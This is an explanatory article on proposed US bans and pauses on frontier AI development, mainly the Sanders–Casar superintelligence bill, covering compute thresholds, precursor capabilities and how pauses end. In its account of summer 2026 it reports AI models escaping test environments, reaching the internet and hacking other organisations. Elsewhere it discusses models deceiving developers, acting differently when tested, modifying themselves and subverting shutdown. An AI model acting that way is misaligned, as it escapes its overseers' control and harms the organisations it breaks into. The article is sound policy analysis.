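# Legal bans on frontier AI development, and how public support for them is measured

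## What a ban on frontier AI development is, and who has proposed one

A ban on frontier AI development is a law that forbids building artificial intelligence beyond a stated size or ability. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most proposals target a level beyond today's models called artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. Some would also halt work on the strongest current models while the government writes safety rules. Congress has not passed such a law. The most comprehensive US proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026.

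### Where in the making of a model a law can act

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are initially random. In the first and usually most expensive stage of training, developers have the network predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. They then train it further on example conversations and on tasks that software can score, such as programming problems. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and sometimes discover abilities late.

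The usual measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the rules for advanced AI in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill generally begin at 10^25 operations. A single chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for the hardware of the mid-2020s, would take about 790 years to perform that many, while ten thousand such chips would take about 29 days. A training run of that size requires a data centre, a lot of money and a plan that a regulator can ask to see.

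The law can therefore act at three points. Before training, it can forbid the run or require the developer to get permission, based on the planned compute, though nobody yet knows for certain what the finished model will be able to do. During training, it can require the developer to test unfinished versions and stop if a dangerous ability appears. After training, it can hold back the release or order changes to a model already in use. The Sanders–Casar bill covers all three points. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, and a new department would monitor the systems in between.

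### Ban, pause, licence and duty to test

People use the word "ban" loosely for several kinds of restriction, which differ in what they let developers do and in what would have to happen before developers could do more.

- A ban has no end date, and only a new law can lift it. The bill's prohibition on developing or deploying superintelligence is one.
- A pause, or moratorium, ends on a date or when a stated condition comes true. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause on buildings instead of models: their bill would block new AI data centres until safeguards are in place, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) reported.
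- Licensing forbids an activity unless an authority has approved it in advance. Under the Sanders–Casar bill companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and the models themselves would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
- A duty to test leaves the developer free to build and release, provided that it has its models or its practices examined. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would require audits and assessments that vary with a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

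A single bill may mix these. The Frontier Act is mainly a duty to test, but according to WLRN it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". That would be a stop order for one firm, not a general pause. A pause can become close to a ban if the condition for lifting it is never met, and so can a licensing requirement if the authority never grants a licence. A proposal's title may therefore not show what it would do.

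### From an open letter to a bill

The modern campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The laboratories carried on training despite the letter, whose signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

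In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter statement, this time with no end date. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates. The statement describes a pause rather than the "ban" in the headline, because it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition. Those conditions are hard to apply because the signatories didn't say who would decide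 when scientists agree or when the public has consented. A bill would have to settle both points.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave the idea of a ban momentum that petitions had not. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* also reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got from outside evaluators' test environments into the real systems of three organisations, and that Meta acknowledged one of its models had hacked another company. The OpenAI case is more alarming than Meta's, because OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to contain them, whereas a misconfigured test gave Meta's model internet access. All of these incidents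 happened during testing, which a rule about public release would not cover.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Within days, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN.

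The executives want a slower pace of development, while Sanders wants a permanent ceiling on AI's intelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts his position with OpenAI's description of raising the limits gradually as safety techniques improve. The executives' statements weaken the objection to the bill that only people outside the industry worry about losing control, but they are poor evidence that the companies would accept a legal prohibition.

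Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. (Some accounts date the introduction to 3 September, when the sponsors had released only a summary.) The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, along with systems that show precursor capabilities such as deceiving humans or modifying their own functions. It would also create a federal regulator, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence advised by a board of experts, and pause the development of advanced AI until the department is running and has issued safety rules. Individuals who violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built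 elsewhere.

### Supporters and critics

The sponsors base their case mainly on the companies' own statements. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each written that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their ability to run it safely, and contend that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. Casar adds that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". He told reporters that no other industry works through voluntary limits that depend on each company's own tolerance for risk. He also stressed that the bill would not affect many AI systems, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs.

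Some employees of AI laboratories support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety research at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes both men and mentions several other employees without naming them. These endorsements show that some people close to the work share the fear behind the bill, but they don't show how common that fear is among their colleagues.

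Others who take the danger seriously prefer a different approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserve credit, but he withheld his endorsement and asked for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. One point of dispute is whether a domestic pause should wait for an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without one. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI will ultimately take cooperation with China, and he cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent, but his bill would start the domestic pause without waiting for a treaty.

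The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the bill. Critics of strict controls most often argue that if American companies stop and Chinese ones do not, the United States will lose its lead and the world will be no safer. This argument is strongest against a long pause by one country alone. It also depends on how far ahead American companies are and whether China would bargain. Axios notes that other sceptics regard talk of an AI apocalypse as hype that serves the industry. They would rather lawmakers dealt with the harm AI does to people now.

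Narrower bills in Congress include the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, neither of which would make superintelligence illegal. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way of shutting them down.

### The White House and Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, three months before the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, Trump chose a voluntary scheme when he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns cyber security. Agencies must strengthen the government's computer systems and set up a clearinghouse through which officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

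Under Section 3 of the order, which covers new models, officials are to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that volunteers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help select those partners. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for that language, and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary design and the 30-day limit.

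The Standard describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing. That is a fair summary of the administration's policy, but the clause only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. Congress could still create a licence by statute. In July, the Congressional Research Service asked members of Congress, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. It warned that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, so the administration has been less hands-off in practice than the order suggests.

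Trump's tone hardened in September, when he dismissed the executives' calls for a slowdown and labelled the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". At the United Nations, he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that the United States is winning.

### The bill after the midterm elections

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Senate bill had not moved by 2 December (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Fortune, 2026). The politics around it had changed, however, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (St. George, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, Scripps News, 2026). By the morning after the vote, they held a 54–44 Senate majority with two races undecided,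 according to the Associated Press count (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026).

S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the new Congress. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he declared AI a national emergency, but this had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare one. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original co-sponsor, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". The incoming Michigan senator Abdul El-Sayed has backed similar proposals, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026).

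A Democratic majority makes hearings and votes much more likely. Sanders is in line to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, which would give him a platform on AI and jobs but no control over the Commerce Committee, where his bill is pending. Passing the ban is harder, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate and Democrats will have at most 56. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote. After the election Trump told Democrats that he has "total veto power", though he said he was open to good ideas. Unless he changes his mind, the ban will need the votes of a good number of Republicans to become law.

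## How a law defines the AI it forbids

A ban's scope depends on how it defines its target. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook for people who draft or interpret AI legislation, assumes that AI has no single correct legal definition. It treats each definition as a choice that affects what a law covers, how officials enforce it and which of them have authority.

Drafters of a ban can specify what it forbids in four main ways. They can define the forbidden AI by outcome (it outperforms humans, or could disempower them), by training compute, or by precursor capability, meaning an ability that the law treats as a step towards superintelligence and restricts in its own right. They can also forbid the activity of using AI to build more AI.

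The Sanders–Casar bill combines these definitions, with different consequences. A developer could never lawfully build a system that met the outcome definition or had a precursor capability. A system above the compute threshold would be subject to the pause and then to a licensing requirement, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes as a charter from the new department. A model below the compute threshold could therefore be exempt from the pause but still illegal because of what it can do.

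### Defining superintelligence by outcome

The sponsors described superintelligence in two ways within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for their 3 September announcement, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Stan's paraphrase of the bill text is close to the later version.

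The change matters for existing models. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that roughly equals human ability across a wide range of work. If Brockman is right, Astra fits the 3 September wording, and a prosecutor could quote him as evidence. The case is much weaker under the 23 September wording, because Astra would have to outperform people in most domains.

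The gap between today's models and the later wording may narrow. In his introduction to the futurist Ramez Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the economics writer Noah Smith considers current AI superhuman in many respects and expects it to become strongly superhuman in most or all of them soon. By his account, AI already meets the first wording and will soon meet the second.

The earlier summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. A model that falls short at release may improve a great deal with extra training or better software tools, so this phrase would have made developers responsible for what other people could turn their models into. The 23 September release omits the phrase. Neither version would cover a chess program or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because each outperforms humans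 in only one narrow field.

Neither summary lists the domains or specifies which humans to compare with. Suppose an evaluator divides cognitive work into 20 domains and finds that a model beats the typical adult in 16 of them and the best specialists in five. The model might count as superintelligent by the first comparison but would fall well short by the second. The evaluator could change the result again by splitting mathematics into ten subfields and leaving negotiation as one. A court would also have to decide whether the "system" is one copy of a model or all of its copies together. A thousand copies with ordinary human ability, each working far faster than a person, might together achieve things that no human organisation could, even if no single copy is more capable than a person at any one task.

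Both versions contain an alternative test that does not require this counting. The 3 September summary covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The later release covers AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity". It drops "undermining", which a prosecutor might have stretched to cover a propaganda campaign.

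Critics of outcome definitions object that officials can't enforce them before the harm occurs. Officials can't test directly whether a system could overthrow a government, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as test scores, simulations and expert opinion, and the developer will bring its own experts. If a system did overthrow a government, there might be no functioning court to hear the case. The duties that the sponsors give the new department include supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which would be necessary only if a developer had already built one. On this view, an outcome definition used alone bans the harm but doesn't restrict the dangerous work that precedes it.

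Defenders of such definitions can answer that criminal law sometimes applies before a crime is complete. The bill would penalise anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, so a company's internal plan to build superintelligence could be evidence long before the system exists. The criminal penalties would also cover reckless violations, so a developer who knowingly ignored a serious risk of creating superintelligence could be guilty without intending to create it. Even if the exact boundary is unclear, a ban also discourages investors, who have little reason to finance a product that nobody could legally sell.

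These answers are convincing for a company that announces superintelligence as its goal, but less so for one that trains a general-purpose model and is surprised by the result. Nuclear law deals with a similar problem by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium as well as bombs. Regulators can measure those materials before anyone builds a weapon, and training compute is the closest equivalent in AI.

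### Counting the operations used in training

Supporters of compute thresholds generally admit that the number is a stand-in for a model's capability. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the count of operations "sort of the best thing we have" in a TribLive article during the debate over California's Senate Bill 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill in 2024. At the time of the debate, researchers had many tests for particular tasks, but no agreed test of whether a model was capable enough to endanger humanity.

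The House bill sets its threshold at 10^25 "integer or floating-point operations", according to The Standard. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Because the bill counts both, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching from one kind of arithmetic to the other.

Developers can estimate the total before they start, with a standard approximation:

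training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, the network performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only the parameters used.

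| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Position against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 billion | 2 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 | Below |
| Mixture of experts | 600 billion, 40 billion active | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Medium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Large | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The medium and large models match the sizes Meta published in 2024 for two of its Llama 3 models, so Meta had exceeded the bill's threshold two years before Sanders and Casar introduced it. Most specialised scientific models fall far below the threshold, which supports Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

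The main advantage of this test is that the developer applies it before training. An inspector can check the result against the number of chips and the hours they ran. The result is clear even when people disagree about how intelligent the finished model will be.

The pause could apply even to very small training runs. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on new material.) Suppose a hospital downloads the large model in the table and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of its own medical notes. This takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the threshold, but would still appear to break the pause because the original model is a covered system.

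#### A fixed number catches less each year

A larger difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. By then a developer could use 6.3 × 10^24 operations, as the medium model did, and get a capability that would take about 5.7 × 10^25 today. That is more than the large model used, yet the developer would still be under the limit. The capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in two years if efficiency only doubled each year, and 10^23 if it improved tenfold each year.

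The House bill addresses this by having the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. To keep covering the same capability under the threefold assumption, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds at each review. Even then, developers could reach the forbidden level with a third of the stated compute just before a review. The cuts would also gradually bring universities and small companies under the law. A secretary who wanted to regulate only the few strongest systems would instead raise the threshold as the leading companies' training runs grew. Someone has to choose between these aims, and no one could adjust the threshold until a secretary takes office.

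California's legislators tried other remedies in Senate Bill 1047. According to a California Senate analysis, an early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also those that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. The second criterion would cover models that reached the same performance with less computing because of better algorithms, but it brings back the problem of measuring ability. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, also required the computing to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This excluded cheaper projects, but as computing prices fell, training runs of the same size would no longer have been covered. This definition would have applied only before 2027.

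#### Distillation and compute spent after pre-training

Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The small model can then perform much better than its own training compute would suggest. The small model in the table uses about a hundredth of the threshold, whether it learns from ordinary web pages or from the answers of a system that took 10^26 operations to train. A law could add the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. Taken literally, though, that rule could cover almost any new model trained on web text, because so much of that text now comes from AI.

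A law also has to settle which stages of training count. The formula covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, the later training on tasks that software can score. If the developer of the medium model used another 3.7 × 10^24 operations this way, the total would reach 10^25. Whether the model had crossed the line would depend on whether the law counted both stages. The AI safety law that California enacted after the veto, as published on CounselStack, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in the Hawley–Blumenthal Senate bill.

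A count of training operations leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions. A company can greatly improve a model's results without more training by having it work on a problem for hours instead of seconds, or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. A threshold on training compute is therefore useful for deciding which projects officials should examine, but it is a poor test of whether a system is dangerous.

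### Listing precursor capabilities

The Sanders–Casar bill also bans certain abilities directly, whatever compute produced them. The text defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six, according to Del Schlangen in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. The list, as Reason and Roll Call report it, includes:

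- the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development";
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to help people make weapons they could not otherwise have made;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

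Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, but Reason's quotations from the text and Roll Call's account of Casar's remarks both indicate that the text prohibits it outright.

Developers or officials can test for such abilities during training, which is an advantage over waiting for superintelligence. In a weapons test, for example, evaluators could give two groups of novices a harmless task that requires similar skills and let only one group use the model. If 10 per cent of the unaided group and 30 per cent of the aided group succeed, the model's uplift is 20 percentage points. Legislators would have to decide how much uplift is too much. Because textbooks and search engines also help novices, evaluators would have to choose what to compare the model with. The knowledge that helps someone make a weapon may also help someone develop a vaccine.

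The capacity to deceive is even harder to define. A chatbot that can write convincing dialogue for a fictional con man, or bluff at poker, has the capacity to deceive humans in the ordinary sense. People who worry about AI deception usually mean something narrower, such as a model that misleads its developers about what it has done. Evaluators can look for this by comparing a model's account of its work with the computer's logs. But if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are unreliable, including those for weapons and hacking.

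Self-modification is also a matter of degree. The phrase "modify its own functions" could cover many existing coding assistants, which change how they will behave by saving notes for later sessions or editing their own instruction files. It could also cover a system that retrained its own parameters without permission, which would be far more worrying.

A test can show that a model has any of these traits but can't prove that it lacks them. A model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with a better set a month after its release. Developers could test honestly and still not know whether they were breaking the law, although a record of careful testing would help them rebut a charge of recklessness. The words "could lead to" add to the uncertainty. If the six traits are only examples, a good memory or skill at long-term planning might also count, and a definition that broad is open to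 constitutional challenge for vagueness.

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the list would outlaw AI that people already use. He cites the sponsors' press release, in which they claim that existing models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the leading models would be illegal as soon as the bill became law.

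This is a strong argument about the text as he quotes it. However, a court would not treat a press release as proof of what a particular model can do, and it could read "automate … the process" to mean the whole of AI research rather than parts of it. Casar seems to intend something like that narrow reading, because in the 23 September release he describes the forbidden ability as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". But the narrow reading would help a developer much less because of the words "or greatly accelerate", since a model can do that while people remain in charge of the research. To ban only full automation, the sponsors would need to change the wording.

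They may also expect to make existing systems legal rather than remove them. Under their summaries, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Removing a capability is difficult. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but this often leaves the underlying ability in place, and someone else can recover it with a little more training.

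### Forbidding AI that builds AI

In November 2026 Casar began campaigning for a narrower law aimed at the first ability on the list, recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI". Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes RSI as a closed loop in which each version of a model produces a more capable one. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" and suggested that it might attract Republican votes. He said that it should apply "until we have better control on the situation", so he was describing a moratorium with a loose condition for lifting it, although his slogan called for a ban.

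The day before Casar's post, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment of Anthropic. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The loop therefore seems to have some effect already, at least on tasks of this kind.

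Forecasters disagree about how much further the automation of AI research will go. Naam, writing in September before METR's assessment, calculated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that AI could realistically become able to automate AI research fully in 2027, though he thinks this is less likely than not. People can support a narrow ban without settling this disagreement if they think the risk is serious enough to stop the process before anyone knows who is right.

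A law could ban models that can do AI research, or it could ban only their use for that research. Banning the models would take them away from everyone, including accountants who use them for spreadsheets. Banning only the use would regulate perhaps a few dozen laboratories and leave other users alone. Officials would check compliance continuously by looking at how the laboratories work.

The main difficulty is deciding how much automation counts as recursive self-improvement. Naam points out that people use the term for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself unaided. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes Casar's target as models that build more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". If that definition were taken literally, a developer could avoid the ban by having one employee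 approve each step. A definition that covered any AI assistance would forbid practices that are now routine. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason.

Building a model also involves many kinds of work. The Hindustan Times article lists AI theory, coding, large-scale engineering, finding new training data, and checking that the model won't cause harm. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already designs new algorithms, but negotiating for a collection of undigitised papers may remain a human job for some time. A drafter would have to decide which of these jobs AI may do. Safety checks are the most awkward case. If the law bans automating them, people may be unable to keep up with the models they are checking,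 but an exemption would give laboratories a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The group wants auditors inside the leading companies and suggests what officials could measure. The companies would have to report the share of research they have automated, their rate of progress, how they divide their research spending and how far they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

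With such reports, Congress could replace a vague phrase with a number, for instance by forbidding a company to automate more than a stated share of its research. Anthropic has already reported that in August its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only general supervision, compared with about 1 per cent early in the year. But the percentage depends on how the company divides its research into tasks and what it counts as general supervision. A company facing a legal limit would have an incentive to choose the definitions that gave the lowest figure, so the law would have to set the method of counting as well as the limit.

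The same researchers also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, along with monitoring of high-stakes experiments and the power to stop them. A speed limit applies to the improvement itself, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI did the work. But it requires an agreed scale for measuring capability, and companies would have to keep testing new models against it during training to know when to stop.

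## How a pause is tied to the creation of a regulator

A pause's lifting condition is the event that ends it. In the Sanders–Casar bill, that event is the creation of a regulator with rules to apply. The strictness of a pause depends on what it bars developers from doing, what has to happen before they can resume, who decides that it has happened, and what follows if it never does.

### The lifting condition in the Sanders–Casar bill

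Sanders calls the pause "immediate", so the ban on training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems would apply from the first day. People could apparently keep using models already on the market, since Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reported Casar's promise that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". But companies often retrain released models to fix faults. If "modify" is read strictly, a developer could not retrain a model to refuse a newly discovered misuse, and nobody would have the authority to order or approve the change until the new department opened.

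Accounts differ on what must happen before the pause can be lifted. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar wrote that the regulator must be "up and running" and have established clear rules and "model review processes". According to Scripps News, the regulator must be fully staffed and have written its safety rules. Roll Call mentions only that it must exist and have issued rules. In the 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders wants the rules "in place".

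These versions could end the pause at very different times. A department can open years before it fills its posts, and it can issue a rule a year before the rule takes effect. "Fully staffed" is the riskiest wording because federal agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a court that took it literally might never find the condition met.

Neither the summary nor the release names an official who would certify that the pause is over. This gap is serious because breaking the pause carries the same penalties as building superintelligence. If the department issues its rules in March with a fifth of its posts empty, and a company starts a training run in April, a prosecutor under a later president could argue that the pause was still in effect when the run began. Congress could remove this risk by requiring the secretary to publish a dated certificate and giving opponents a short period, perhaps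 60 days, to challenge it in court.

Licensing would follow the pause, so each company would have to wait until officials had dealt with its applications. The sponsors' summaries also give no end date for the pause. If the department never opened, only Congress could end the pause.

### The data-centre moratorium that only Congress can end

Sanders's earlier bill, S. 4214, has a very different lifting condition. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed until" Congress has passed one or more laws that ensure:

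- federal review and approval of AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- a share for workers in the economic gains from AI and robotics, including policies to prevent job losses and to spread the companies' wealth;
- for every AI data centre built or upgraded afterwards, no increase in consumers' electricity bills, no harm to the climate or the environment, no government subsidy, union jobs, and a right for affected communities to approve or reject the project.

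One of those laws must also contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium", so only Congress can certify that the condition is met. Otherwise, a builder could ask a judge to rule that some new law already ensured that AI benefited workers, a question few judges would know how to decide.

The list of protections does not bind a future Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without enacting any of them. The list only states what the sponsors want in place before the moratorium ends. Because only a new law could end the moratorium, it is effectively a ban, and a presidential veto or a filibuster by 41 senators could keep it in force. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted to allow time for federal safeguards, but the bill sets no time limit. The bill's findings quote the 2025 superintelligence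 statement, but the bill does not make scientific consensus or public consent a condition for ending the moratorium.

The moratorium would halt construction at sites used to develop or run AI at scale, and at sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks. It would limit growth in the country's total computing power, but it would not cap the size of a training run or stop anyone from training a model in an existing data centre. The bill would also forbid exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The export ban has a separate condition for being lifted for each country, so it could continue long after construction resumed in the United States.

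The House companion, H.R. 9442, went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs on 24 June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Some communities have already acted without a federal right to reject projects. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, with about 33 restrictive measures passing. Voters' main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

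### California's halt on new nuclear plants

The longest American test of a ban that lasts until a condition is met, with no deadline, began in June 1976. Californians were about to vote on Proposition 15, an initiative that would have severely restricted nuclear power. Days before the vote, state legislators passed milder laws, and voters then rejected the initiative.

One of those laws stops the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must then report its finding to the legislature, where either house has 100 legislative days to reject it. The law sets no date for any of these bodies to act. In 1978 the commission concluded that no such technology existed, and it reaffirmed that conclusion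 in 2005.

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued, arguing that federal nuclear law displaced the state's. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the halt. Justice Byron White wrote that nuclear safety is a federal matter, so a state moratorium based on safety would fail, but that states keep their traditional authority over whether a power plant is needed and what it will cost. California had argued that without a disposal method, spent fuel would fill the reactors' storage pools and might force them to shut down, leaving customers with unpredictable bills. The Court accepted this economic purpose and did not look for a hidden one. It added that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs".

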